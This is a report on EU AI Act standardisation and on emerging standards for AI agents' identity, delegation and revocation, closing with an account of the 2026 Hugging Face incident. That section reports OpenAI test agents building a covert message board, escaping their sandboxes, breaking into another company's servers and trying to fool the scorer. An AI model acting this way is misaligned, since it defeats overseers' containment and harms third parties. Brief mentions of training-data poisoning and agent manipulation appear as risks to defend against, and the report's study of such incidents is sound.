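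A quality management system is a company's documented set of policies, procedures and responsibilities. Article 17 requires a provider to have procedures for designing and testing its system, managing data, handling incidents and monitoring the system after sale. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes the standard as a framework for governance, documentation and control over the system's life cycle. The standard applies to every sector.

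EN 18286, the first cited standard, reportedly gives a presumption of conformity only for Article 17(1) and part of Article 11(1), on technical documentation. If the CV company follows it, authorities must presume that the company has suitable procedures for testing its program, but not that the program passes a suitable test. The European Commission's amended request describes a presumption for Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements for the system itself. Of these, EN 18286 covers only the part of Article 11(1).

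Starting with quality management made some sense, because a company needs procedures before it can apply the other standards. Article 17 is also largely about paperwork and responsibilities, so the committee could finish the text without deciding how much bias or error is acceptable.

CEN-CENELEC's target for the remaining standards was the end of 2026, and EN 18286 is the only standard known to have been cited so far. Its enquiry began in late 2025 and its citation took effect in October 2026, so the last stages took nearly a year. At that pace, a draft that enters its enquiry after December 2026 would probably miss the December 2027 deadline. Skipping the formal vote could save a few months, but providers also need time to change their systems once they can read the final text.

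### Rights that engineers cannot settle

Critics suspect that no one on a technical committee is really responsible for fundamental rights. Engineers can measure how a program treats different groups, but discrimination is also a legal question.

Suppose the CV program recommends 30 of every 100 men who apply for a warehouse job and 21 of every 100 women, so women are recommended at 70% of the rate for men. A standard can require the provider to calculate this figure, look for the cause and record what it did. The cause may be a question about lifting heavy loads. Whether that question is justified depends on the job and on equality law, so a test that works the same way for every product cannot settle it, and a court may have to.

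JTC 21 is now responsible for the part of the problem that a technical rule can improve, through its drafts on risk, data and bias. Some of the right people are also involved in its work. The European Trade Union Confederation leads its task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organization ANEC has experts in every working group. Equinet, a network of national equality bodies, also takes part. The national authorities that protect fundamental rights can request a provider's documents through the market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale. Governments and the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard that falls short of the law.

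These arrangements cover measurement and judgment separately. The weak point is the step between them, where the provider decides which differences to investigate and which groups to compare. If the final standard on bias leaves these choices open, an authority might receive thorough records about sex and age but none about disability. It will be clear whether the standard closes this gap only once the Commission has reviewed the text.

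### Risk to the company and risk to other people

ISO and IEC's AI subcommittee, SC 42, published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It specifies how an organization should manage its AI work, and companies can get certified to it. European standards bodies prefer to use international texts, so JTC 21 could have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 instead of writing EN 18286.

The Commission ruled this out because ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act have different aims and different concepts of risk. As is usual in management standards, ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and it covers harm to anyone, including people who have no dealings with the provider.

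Suppose the CV program wrongly rejects 200 disabled applicants a year. Most never find out why. One sues and settles for €20,000, while fixing the program would cost €150,000. A company that considers only its own objectives might reasonably accept the risk. Under the Act, it must consider the harm to all 200 applicants, however few of them sue.

ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organizations to assess how their AI affects individuals and society, so a conscientious company could use it to find the problem. But the company sets its own criteria for what to do next, as medical device manufacturers did under ISO 14971. For medical devices, CEN addressed the resulting mismatch with EU law in an annex, but the Commission judged the mismatch for AI too great to resolve that way.

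JTC 21 therefore owns the risk, and a cited standard covers the management part. A buyer may still mistake an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for evidence that the program complies with the Act. Companies that sell worldwide also have to satisfy two management standards, although they can combine much of the work.

### Several texts on cybersecurity

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attacks, including those that exploit how AI learns. For example, someone might add 500 invented CVs to the CV program's training data, each listing the same college and marked as a successful hire. The program would then favour graduates of that college. Ordinary security checks could miss this because the attacker has not stolen a password or broken into a server.

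Three standards bodies have texts on the security of AI:

- ISO and IEC's security subcommittee, SC 27, is responsible for ISO/IEC 27090, which gives guidance on threats to AI systems.
- ETSI has a baseline of security requirements for AI models and systems.
- JTC 21 is drafting prEN 18282 to support Article 15.

Only the JTC 21 draft responds to the Commission's request, which was addressed to CEN and CENELEC but not to ETSI. A provider can use the other two texts as evidence, but they give no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. This conflict is milder than the one over MPLS because the law determines which text gives that presumption. The guidance in ISO/IEC 27090 would in any case be hard to cite, since for radio equipment the Commission withheld the presumption from sections that contained only guidance.

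The more important division is between the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements counts as meeting those in Article 15 of the AI Act, but only as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 requirements. A manufacturer could follow a general security standard, declare its product secure and wrongly assume that it has dealt with the risk of poisoned training data.

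Responsibility for poisoned data is also unclear between two of JTC 21's own drafts, one on datasets and the other on cybersecurity. The experts on each draft may leave it to the other group, since poisoned data is both an attack and bad data. The Commission's 2025 review had already identified poor fit between standards as one of the main problems. JTC 21 has a forum for technical coherence that can assign such cases, and Commission officials attend it. However, the official registered from the Commission's cybersecurity unit is one of two observers the Commission describes as less actively involved.

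JTC 21 is therefore responsible for the cybersecurity of high-risk AI, under a work item and a law, but its draft had no legal effect when EN 18286 was cited. If JTC 21 stated which draft covers poisoned data, as ISO did with its table of vehicle hazards, the suspected gap would be small.

### Models behind the systems

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform many tasks, and other companies build products on them. The Act sets separate duties for the providers of these models. The Commission's request for standards leaves out these duties, and a Code of Practice covers them instead.

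Independent experts drafted the code, which companies can choose to sign. It includes commitments on copyright and, for the most capable models, on systemic risks such as large-scale attacks. A company can rely on an approved code to show that it meets its duties, but the code does not give the presumption of conformity that a cited standard does.

Commitment 8 of the EU GPAI Code of Practice deals directly with risk ownership, though within each company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of the commitment, describes four responsibilities that providers must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Management must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The analysis focuses on how companies should assign these responsibilities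 because it finds that part most in need of clarification.

Under the definition used here, the risk has an owner even though no standards body is writing a harmonised standard for it. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises the Act, has the legal remit, an approved code and exclusive powers over the providers of these models. A standard would have been slower, given how long JTC 21 needed for the high-risk texts, and model developers change their methods every few months. However, a voluntary code binds a company only while it remains a signatory, although the Act's duties apply to all providers.

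The boundary between a model and a system is less clear. Suppose a small company builds a CV-screening program on another company's general-purpose model. If the model ranks some names lower because of what it learned in training, the small company is responsible for the result, even though it did not choose the training data and cannot inspect it. The AI Office supervises the model, while a national authority normally supervises the program. If the same company or group makes both, the AI Office supervises both, with some exceptions.

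The Act requires model providers to give those who build on their models enough information to meet their own duties. How much is enough depends on the high-risk standards, which did not exist when the code was finished. If a dataset standard requires records the model provider never kept, the small company cannot follow it. Nobody has yet written a method for this shared part, so of the four suspected gaps it comes closest to leaving a risk without an owner. The problem grows when systems act on their own through other companies' software.

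### Criticism of the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. The group argued that a few large technology companies dominate the work, and that the public should be able to see who writes cited standards because they form part of EU law. It asked the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests.

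The Commission pointed to a March 2025 survey by JTC 21's inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the Commission holds no official statistics, the results are on a platform that requires a login, and a consultant without a declared client might count as independent. Headcount is also a poor measure of who writes the text, since one full-time engineer can contribute more than five volunteers.

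Money affects who can take part. On average, the Commission pays €1.37 million a year to ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 to the trade union confederation for all their work on standards, of which AI is a small part. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, receives €1.65 million. It leads the working group that handles risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, so large companies do not hold every important position. The Commission acknowledges that such organizations still struggle with long procedures, high costs and a shortage of skills.

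The two sides disagreed more sharply about secrecy. CEN and CENELEC keep their working documents within their own system. Their code of conduct bars participants who use information from a meeting from revealing the speaker's identity or employer, unless the official minutes contain it or the speaker agrees. The Commission refused to apply its expert-group rules, which require members to have no conflict of interest. Companies that sell AI could not meet that condition, so the committee would lose much of its technical knowledge.

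That is a good reason not to exclude them, but publishing the name of each expert's employer would exclude nobody. The Commission also argued that CEN and CENELEC are private organizations, that disclosure could harm their business, and that the platform shows only which national institute sent each expert. Its final argument was that the Court's 2024 ruling on free access applies only once the Commission has cited a standard. This is legally plausible, but companies and other interests shape a standard's content before it is cited, so later access reveals the rule but not who influenced it.

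CEN-CENELEC replied that it had done more than usual for AI, with a public website, an online group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Anyone can also comment through a national member during the public enquiry.

In an April letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the Court had not ruled on documents from the drafting stage and asked whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness. On 25 November she found no maladministration, as summarized in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026). She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of their texts and is working to involve civil society.

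The European Ombudsman nevertheless suggested several ways for the Commission to encourage more openness. Her office published the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). She cannot force the Commission to follow her suggestions. The Commission has limited power over the internal rules of private organizations, though it pays for part of their work and can set conditions in its requests.

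The complaint also raises the question of whether the Commission can judge the standards it receives. For AI, it has replaced outside consultants with its own staff in the AI Office, supported by its research centre. Seven officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, where they may explain the law and comment on drafts but do not write them. This should allow misreadings of the Act to be caught earlier than in a final review. But officials who have advised a committee for years may find it harder to reject its work at the end.

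### The Commission's own specifications

As a fallback, Article 41 lets the Commission adopt common specifications when a standards body refuses a request, misses the deadline, or delivers a text that does not comply with the request or does not adequately address fundamental rights. It can do so only if no cited standard covers the requirement and none is likely to arrive within a reasonable time. Providers that follow common specifications get the same presumption of conformity as those that follow harmonised standards. Other providers must show that their own solutions are at least as good as the common specifications.

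This power could give every high-risk requirement an owner of last resort, and the missed 2025 deadline gave the Commission grounds to consider using it. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission wrote that it was not planning to do so. It preferred to support JTC 21 and might issue guidance to fill the gaps, but it would reconsider if it found the finished standards unsatisfactory. Guidance is quicker to write, but following it gives providers no presumption of conformity.

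There are practical reasons for the caution. The Commission would need many of the experts who already write for JTC 21, and a rival text could take them away from the committee or lead companies to wait to see which version prevails. Besides the copyright problem, Kommerskollegium warned of fragmentation if the EU extends common specifications to more laws before reforming the standards system.

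However, the Commission's restraint shifted the burden of the delay to job applicants and others affected by high-risk systems, who lost 16 months of protection while companies gained that time to prepare. Under the regulation that moved the dates, the Commission is now expected to have supporting measures ready in time. For common specifications to be useful by December 2027, the Commission would have to start writing them well before it knows whether the last JTC 21 drafts will be late.

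## Who standardizes an AI agent's identity and permissions

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions on someone's behalf through tools or other software. It may deal with companies its maker has never heard of, and those companies need to know who sent it, what it may do and whether its permission still holds. At least six organizations were working on parts of this problem in 2026, with several candidates to set the standard for some parts and hardly any for others.

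### A trip for €900

Suppose Maya asks her assistant, an AI agent, to book a flight to Lisbon and a hotel for at most €900 in total. The assistant buys a €420 flight from an airline. It then hires a travel company's booking agent, which pays for a €430 hotel room through a payment company. That evening Maya tells the assistant to cancel the hotel but keep the flight.

| Event | Who has to check | What they have to check |
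|---|---|---|
| Maya sets the task | The assistant's provider | That the request comes from Maya, and what limits she set |
| The assistant looks for a hotel agent | The assistant | That the agent it finds really belongs to the travel company |
| The assistant hires the booking agent | The travel company | Which agent is asking, for whom, and how much it may spend |
| The booking agent pays | The payment company | That Maya's permission extends to this agent and covers €430 |
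| Maya cancels the hotel | Everyone acting on her permission | That it has ended for the hotel but not for the flight |
| Something goes wrong | Maya, an insurer or a court | Who did what, and who answers for it |

These checks need different information. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that knowing which software is making a request reveals little about whether to allow it. A service can confirm that an agent has authority without learning who granted it. The payment company needs to know that someone with €900 to spend approved the purchase, but not that Maya is travelling to a job interview. If every company in the chain uses the same identifier for her, somebody could later combine their records and find out about the interview.

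### Acting for Maya without posing as her

The easiest design gives the assistant Maya's own access to her accounts. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), a post on a security blog, argues that most agents still work this way. If someone tricks the assistant into buying five rooms, the travel company's records show only that Maya bought them. The OpenID Foundation writes the standards behind many "sign in with" buttons. Darinor reports that in October 2025 the foundation recommended that agents act under delegated authority instead of impersonating users.

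The IETF has had a format for delegation since January 2020. Its OAuth working group writes the rules that let a person give one program access to an account in another without sharing a password. The program receives a token, a piece of data that shows what it may do. Under RFC 8693, a token can name the person (in the `sub` field) and the program acting for them (in the `act` field). The token for Maya's hotel could name Maya, the booking agent and, nested inside the agent's `act` field, the assistant that gave it the task.

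This works less well in a long chain. Under RFC 8693, the recipient should base its decision on the person and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. If the assistant has a history of misbehaving, the payment company can see the assistant's name in the token but should not refuse the payment for that reason. A server that both sides trust also has to issue the new token. One company can easily arrange that for its own programs, but Maya's provider and the travel company may never have dealt with each other.

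Another IETF group, WIMSE, works on how running programs prove their identity to each other, usually with credentials that expire quickly. In August 2026 it was adopting a draft on agent identity and authorization that relies on OAuth for the details of delegation. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) compares this work, now called the AI Identity Management System (AIMS), with two independent proposals that are both named AAuth. One, by Dick Hardt, has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation. The other, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth. A product that "supports AAuth" could therefore support either proposal.

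The OAuth and WIMSE working groups held a joint session at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. According to Flanagan, participants discussed a weakness in OAuth's identifiers, which do not clearly separate a piece of software from one running copy of it. If 10,000 people use the same assistant and Maya's copy starts sending fraudulent bookings, a travel company that can identify only the software must block all 10,000 customers or none. If the assistant creates a temporary helper to compare room prices, the company also has to decide whether the helper counts as the same agent.

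Several other organizations cover some of the same ground:

- The Agentic AI Foundation, set up under the Linux Foundation in December 2025, is home to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data. MCP's authorization rules build on OAuth. The Linux Foundation also hosts Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents.
- W3C has community groups on agents. One discussed using an OpenID standard to establish trust between agents that communicate over A2A, as Chang (2025) reported to its mailing list. Another, the Semantic Agent Communication Community Group, lists identity and delegation in its draft charter. Anyone can join such a group, but its reports are not W3C standards.
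- NIST, the US standards agency, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. In October its staff published a set of design principles, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, as part of a series on agent identity, authentication and authorization.

NIST's guidance could influence all the others, because US agencies and their suppliers often follow it. But it does not supply the shared format that two companies' agents need to read each other's tokens. Those formats come from the IETF, the OpenID Foundation and the open-source projects.

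### Finding the booking agent

Before the assistant can hire the travel company's agent, it has to find that agent. If it knows the company's internet domain, it could start with the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into addresses. If it knows only that Maya needs a room in Lisbon, it has to search among unfamiliar agents.

In July 2026, at the IETF's meeting in Vienna, supporters of DAWN, a proposed group on agent discovery, held a "birds of a feather" session, which tests whether enough people want a new working group and agree on its task. The IETF (2026) recorded a long argument over scope. One participant complained that the group would solve the easy part, which resembles DNS, and had no plan for anything difficult. Others thought that searching the whole internet by capability was impossible and wanted to exclude it. Several wanted the group to deal with trust, since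 an assistant searching for unfamiliar agents will sometimes find malicious ones. The responsible area director, one of the IETF's senior engineers, insisted on a narrow scope so that the group could finish something.

The IETF did not approve the proposed group in July. In August the steering group voted on a revised charter, and one member, Roman Danyliw, blocked it. In the IETF's ballot, he asked how discovery "between organizations" differed from discovery across the internet. The draft also required the proposed group only to "consider" confidentiality and integrity, and he asked whether the group could therefore ignore them.

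The approved charter, the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), is clearer on both points. It limits discovery to a local network, a single organization, or cooperating parties that already have a trust relationship. It also requires the group to protect the integrity of discovery information, though it no longer mentions confidentiality. The charter rules out:

- searching for agents across the wider internet
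- catalogues of what agents can do, beyond a minimum of public information
- managing agents' identities
- evaluating whether an agent deserves trust, beyond securing the exchange itself

DAWN's work should therefore help Maya's assistant look up the agents of a travel company that its provider already works with, but it will not help the assistant choose among unknown hotel agents. Unlike the charter for AI crawler preferences, DAWN's charter names neighbouring groups that DAWN must coordinate with, including WIMSE and OAuth, but it names no group to evaluate trust.

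Many people have proposed other ways to find agents. In July a team from Ericsson, including former IETF chair Jari Arkko, published a survey of them. Hayes (2026), in *IETF Publishes First Map of Agent Discovery Fragmentation*, summarizes it for the news site Forkast. The headline overstates the IETF's role, because the survey is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit. The survey compares how more than 15 mechanisms handle lookup, names, descriptions, trust and interaction. Four of the mechanisms are rival ways of using DNS.

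The survey identifies eight gaps. According to Hayes, the most important is the lack of a standard for semantic discovery, or finding an agent by what it can do. Others include incompatible links between directories, inconsistent formats for describing agents, and no standard way to manage an agent from its creation to its retirement. The survey also finds that DNS and website certificates are not enough to establish trust. A certificate can prove that the assistant has reached the travel company's domain, but it doesn't identify the agent answering there. An old test version of the booking agent on the same domain would pass the same check.

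### One budget, several spenders

Maya set one limit for the whole trip, but several companies spend her money. Suppose the assistant passes on only the €900 limit. The flight costs €420 and the booking agent chooses a €600 room. Each purchase is within the limit, but together they cost €1,020.

The assistant can prevent this by subtracting the flight first and giving the booking agent permission to spend only €480. Since 2023, RFC 9396 has given OAuth tokens a format for stating an amount and a payee. But if the booking agent then hires a hotel agent and an airport transfer agent and gives each the full €480, the problem recurs one level down. A payment company that sees one valid token can't tell how many others exist. Either every agent must divide its allowance correctly, or somebody must keep a running total that all the payment companies consult.

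An agent further down the chain may also need rights that the assistant never had. For example, the booking agent might use the travel company's own account with the hotel. In the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), one participant said of delegation in general that narrowing a permission often means adding rights within a smaller area. Another worried that the authorization information would be very complicated and that nobody had shown how to handle it safely.

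Hardt told the same session that AAuth groups many interactions under a "mission", such as Maya's whole trip. A running total might then be kept for each mission. Another participant mentioned a separate proposal for authorization tied to a mission, and the overlap between the two was unclear.

Companies have published their own protocols for agent payments without waiting for the IETF. In September 2025 Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, in which signed "mandates" record what a person asked for and approved. The same month OpenAI and Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which can restrict an agent's payment token to one seller and a maximum amount. Visa followed in October with a protocol that lets merchants recognize approved agents, using signatures like those of the IETF's Web Bot Auth group. These companies have good reason to get the payment step right, since card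 networks and their banks already divide the cost of fraud among themselves. A merchant may have to support several of these protocols to sell to every agent.

Passkeys from the FIDO Alliance, an industry consortium, can perform the strictest version of the check. They let a person approve a login or payment on their own device, usually with a fingerprint or face scan. If Maya approves each purchase this way, the payment company has strong evidence of her consent, but she has to interrupt what she is doing every time, which defeats much of the purpose of having an assistant. *Agentic AI communications* (2026), an IETF blog post, raises this problem with a restaurant booking and asks whether standardized approvals would cause "prompt fatigue", where people confirm requests without reading them.

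### Withdrawing permission

When Maya cancels the hotel, the companies involved may not find out immediately. Many services check a token's signature and expiry time without checking with the issuer. If the booking agent received a one-hour token at 18:00 and Maya withdraws permission at 18:05, such a service will accept the token until 19:00. Five-minute tokens would limit the delay to five minutes, but an agent waiting overnight for a cheaper room would have to renew its token about a hundred times.

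Existing standards cover single links in the chain. Since 2013, OAuth has let a program tell the issuing server to cancel a token. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation completed the Shared Signals specifications, which let one company notify another that it has ended a session. Both methods work when the sender knows whom to notify. Maya's assistant knows about the travel company but may not know which payment company the booking agent chose. If it doesn't, the notice has to pass along the chain, and it stops at any agent that has crashed or shut down.

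A cancellation also can't reverse a payment that has already gone through. The hotel's refund terms and consumer law determine whether Maya gets the €430 back. A protocol can only ensure that the cancellation arrives in time and doesn't also cancel the flight.

The proposal closest to Maya's problem was agentproto, which held its own session in Vienna on 23 July. Its supporters, from companies including Cisco, Huawei, Nokia, China Mobile and Alibaba, argued that agents need a new protocol for long-running sessions. Their example was a business trip with the instruction "cancel the hotel, keep the flight". HTTP, which carries ordinary web requests, treats each request separately and has no built-in way to end one part of a joint task.

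In a show of hands, 154 people favoured forming the group and 51 opposed it, but 124 rejected the scope in the draft charter and 38 supported it. Several participants preferred a narrower scope, such as carrying context (the information that belongs to a task) from one agent to the next. One noted that the charter omitted revocation and that revocation is much harder than starting a session, especially when the agent is no longer available.

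The proposal also fit awkwardly with existing protocols. One participant asked why the MCP and A2A communities, which already manage context on a large scale, would rebuild their work on top of a new IETF protocol. Another pointed out that the next version of MCP would remove sessions, just as agentproto proposed to add them underneath. The IETF session chairs' slides listed MCP, A2A, OAuth, WIMSE and DAWN as related work that the group could coordinate with but not direct. In *Agent Communication Protocols*, their request for the IETF session, the supporters expected coordination to happen through people who take part in both communities rather than through formal letters. An MCP participant had already proposed a change to the charter.

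By October, DAWN's charter listed agentproto among the groups it would coordinate with, so the proposal had survived the vote on its scope. A third Vienna session, on secure collaboration between agents in different networks, was less successful, and Forkast describes its end as a quiet exit.

In November an IETF session discussed the kind of records that Maya would need in a dispute. The session, named AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability), considered a draft charter for tracing what agents do and on whose authority. Its agenda included use cases for an individual user and for a company whose agents set up cloud services, along with a talk on privacy and the difference between logging and auditing. A log can record that the booking agent paid €430, but an auditor must also be able to establish whether Maya's permission covered the payment. Records that show this more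 completely also reveal more about her.

### Study Group 17 writes to the IETF

ITU-T's Study Group 17, which deals with security, has the broadest written programme on agents, and had begun writing to the IETF about them before the Vienna sessions. In *LS on SG17 AI For Good AI Security Workshop Report and Presentations* (2025), it sent the results of a workshop and gave the IETF less than three weeks to comment. In *LS on the progress of the Correspondence Group on SG17 Strategy* (2026), it asked for views on a strategy to make it the lead group for AI security within ITU-T.

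| Date | Letter | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | Workshop report, sent to the IETF | 1 December | IETF still listed it as "Action Needed" in March 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | Draft AI security strategy, sent to the IETF | 9 March | IETF lists it as "Action Taken" |
| 26 June 2026 | Agent programme and six requests, sent to the IETF | 31 August | IETF replied on 1 September |
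| 30 July 2026 | Agent programme, sent separately to the OpenID Foundation and the GSMA | 30 September | – |

ITU-T Study Group 17's June letter, *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026), lists 25 work items, 17 of which the group created at a single meeting in Geneva that month. They range from agents in public health services to the weaknesses of OpenClaw, an agent framework. Only one, a general text on AI security requirements, had reached the first stage of approval. Ten carry the code for technical reports, which inform readers but are not Recommendations.

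Six of the 25 concern identity and belong to the same subgroup:

- terminology and design guidelines for managing agents' identities
- a report on digital identity that works worldwide for people, companies and agents
- security requirements for agents whose identity systems use distributed ledgers, the technology behind cryptocurrencies
- a standard data model for an agent's identity
- a framework that uses decentralized identity systems
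- a framework called ATHENA for "telco-grade" identity

At least three of these would need to agree on what an agent's identity contains. Other ITU-T groups have agent projects too. In April, Study Group 11's *LS on the initiation of new Technical Report QSTR.ACC* (2026) announced a report on networks for collaborating agents. Study Group 21 has a Recommendation on agent interoperability, and Management Company Elixir's *Proposed reply to SG21 liaison statement on Recommendation ITU-T F.748.93* (2026) suggested a response on behalf of Study Group 17. Study Group 13 has sent the IETF a letter about its own activities. Lead status would help Study Group 17 coordinate these groups but would not affect the IETF.

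The June letter made six requests of the IETF and its research arm:

1. Share their plans for agent security, identity and trust, and explore new ways of working together.
2. Consider making a table that maps IETF work onto the 25 items, to show overlaps.
3. Take part in a workshop on 9 July and in a new ITU focus group on trust and identity.
4. Take the identity guidelines as the first candidate for agreeing on a common identity stack, meaning a set of standards that work together, for agents and people.
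5. Propose concrete ways to align the leadership of the two organizations.
6. Invite Study Group 17 to present its work at the Vienna meeting.

The letter reached the Internet Architecture Board (IAB) on 1 July, according to the IAB (2026). The workshop took place on 9 July and the Vienna meeting ended on 24 July, so two of the requests expired weeks before the deadline for answering them.

The mapping table was the most useful idea. It would take a few days' work and might reveal gaps as well as overlaps, which is rarely the aim of a liaison letter. The IETF had already begun a similar exercise in March, when it held a session to summarize agent work at W3C, 3GPP and the Linux Foundation as well as its own (the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*). The requests for an identity stack and aligned leadership were much harder to grant. IETF leaders cannot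 commit working groups to a design, because those groups decide by rough consensus and their volunteers cannot be forced to give up OAuth.

The IETF answered one day after the deadline, according to ITU's list of the exchange (2026). ITU filed the answer, the IETF's *LS/i/r on Agentic AI, prior and after the SG17 5th plenary* (2026), with its subgroups for identity and AI security, and only people with member accounts can open ITU's copy. A week later, ITU's list showed no further letter. Such an answer may commit no one to much, as an IETF reply to ETSI from the year before shows. In the IETF's *In response to your liaison statement* (2025), two IETF engineers thanked ETSI for news of its work on agents, said they knew of no plans to refer to that work, listed IETF groups and explained how individuals could take part.

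The IETF's own work continued as before, regardless of what the reply to Study Group 17 offered. WIMSE went ahead with AIMS. DAWN's charter, approved seven weeks later, names IETF groups as its partners and mentions outside standards bodies only in general terms. The contact in Vienna was personal, with Study Group 17's chair, Arnaud Taddei, speaking at both the DAWN and agentproto sessions. At agentproto he opposed the planned framework, recommended using ITU's work and asked the group not to redefine identity concepts that others were already developing.

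ITU launched the focus group in July to work on terms, trust models and an identity stack for people and agents. CADE's *ITU launches focus group on trust and identity for autonomous AI agents* (2026) adds that the group will study how to keep agents accountable and under human oversight. The group is free and open to anyone, which removes one obstacle for IETF engineers. But a focus group prepares material for its parent group and can't approve a Recommendation. Its second meeting is planned for January 2027, so it is unlikely to settle anything before companies choose their formats.

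The IETF and ITU-T fought over MPLS because carriers were buying equipment that followed ITU-T's design. A similar fight over agents is less likely, since MCP already uses OAuth and the companies behind the leading agents are not waiting for an ITU-T Recommendation. Study Group 17 will more likely finish requirements that few developers read. Telephone companies and governments that base their purchases on ITU standards could still adopt those requirements, and agents on their networks would then need a way to translate between two kinds of identity.

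### Is the work fragmented?

Agentproto's supporters warned of fragmentation, and headlines about Ericsson's survey carried the same warning, but Flanagan saw less duplication between W3C and the IETF than expected. These views are more compatible than they seem because they describe different settings. W3C and IETF working groups have written charters that are reviewed for overlap. DAWN leaves identity to others, agentproto left discovery to DAWN in its draft charter, and W3C's agent groups are community groups that can't issue standards.

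The duplication is among proposals for the same task, such as the two AAuths or the four uses of DNS, and between organizations that don't review each other's charters. Some of it is healthy. A participant in the agentproto session suggested that "fragmentation" could be another word for early experiments, and nobody yet has enough experience to choose the best way to find or identify an agent. The experiments become a problem if large companies build products on incompatible formats before one is widely adopted.

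Careful charters can also let a task fall between groups. The table applies this to Maya's trip as of early December 2026.

| Task | Main candidates | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an agent of a known partner | DAWN, rival DNS proposals | DAWN has the remit but no finished protocol |
| Finding an unknown agent anywhere | Private directories | DAWN excludes it |
| Proving which agent is asking | WIMSE, OpenID Foundation, Study Group 17 | Competing claims |
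| Showing whom it acts for | OAuth, two AAuth proposals, Study Group 17 | Competing claims |
| Paying | Google, OpenAI and Stripe, Visa | Competing claims |
| Keeping the whole trip under €900 | Proposals for "missions" | Early ideas |
| Withdrawing permission along the whole chain | OAuth and OpenID for single links | Nobody clearly covers the whole chain |
| Recording who did what | AUDIT, Study Group 17 | Proposals |
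| Naming who answers for an agent | Study Group 17 | Assumed ownership at the IETF |

Searching the whole internet may not belong on a list of unowned risks, since several of the engineers who know the subject best doubt that any protocol could do it. Withdrawal is a stronger case because engineers can describe what the rule should achieve, and the separate tools exist. Study Group 17's item on ledger-based identity mentions consistent revocation, but would cover only agents that use that technology.

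Responsibility for an agent is the clearest example of a task that gets lost between standards groups. In Vienna, a participant told the agentproto session that its draft charter left identity to WIMSE and OAuth, whose credentials expire when the work is done. He asked whether the group would name a durable owner, a person or company that remains responsible afterwards, or assume that someone else was covering it. Another participant asked how to record who is legally liable and said that the American Bar Association was interested. Two days earlier, the first participant had asked DAWN to state which identity and accountability properties it depended on and who would supply them. DAWN's approved charter excludes identity management.

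Study Group 17's planned data model would link an agent's identity to its "controllers", which is close to what he wanted. The item meets two of the three conditions for ownership, a remit and an active project, but the group has no evident way to get the result into MCP, A2A or OAuth. Suppose the company behind Maya's assistant closes a month after the trip, and the hotel finds that the assistant also reserved a conference room in her name. The token has expired, and unless the travel company kept its own record, the hotel has no standard way to find out who to ask.

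## Agent behaviour that crosses system and company boundaries

The agents on Maya's trip did what someone had asked, but it was hard to prove who had asked for what. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing contacted each other and broke into another company's systems, though nobody had asked them to do either. Rules on identity and permissions would have done little to stop them, because the agents built their own communication channels and used login details that other people had left exposed on the internet.

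### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software weaknesses, partly to decide which safeguards they would need before release. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer meant to be cut off from the internet and from other agents. But the agents could use an internal service that supplied software packages. They turned it into a message board and found ways through it to the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). From there, some got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

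OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' transcripts at its offices for a total of six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was allowed to remove non-public information from the report, but the researchers took no payment and say they flagged every redaction that mattered to their conclusions.

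The agents seem to have been trying to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Within hours the agents had a way to produce the answer to any task. But they concluded from a published paper about the test that the scorer would also check how they had found the answer, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about fooling it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

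The dates below come from OpenAI's account and, for 27 June, from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents, during training |
| Late May | An internal team notices message board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide that the evaluation can continue |
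| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the package service fails, and later rebuilds the service |
| 8 July | Evaluations are running again, and agents set up a new message board |
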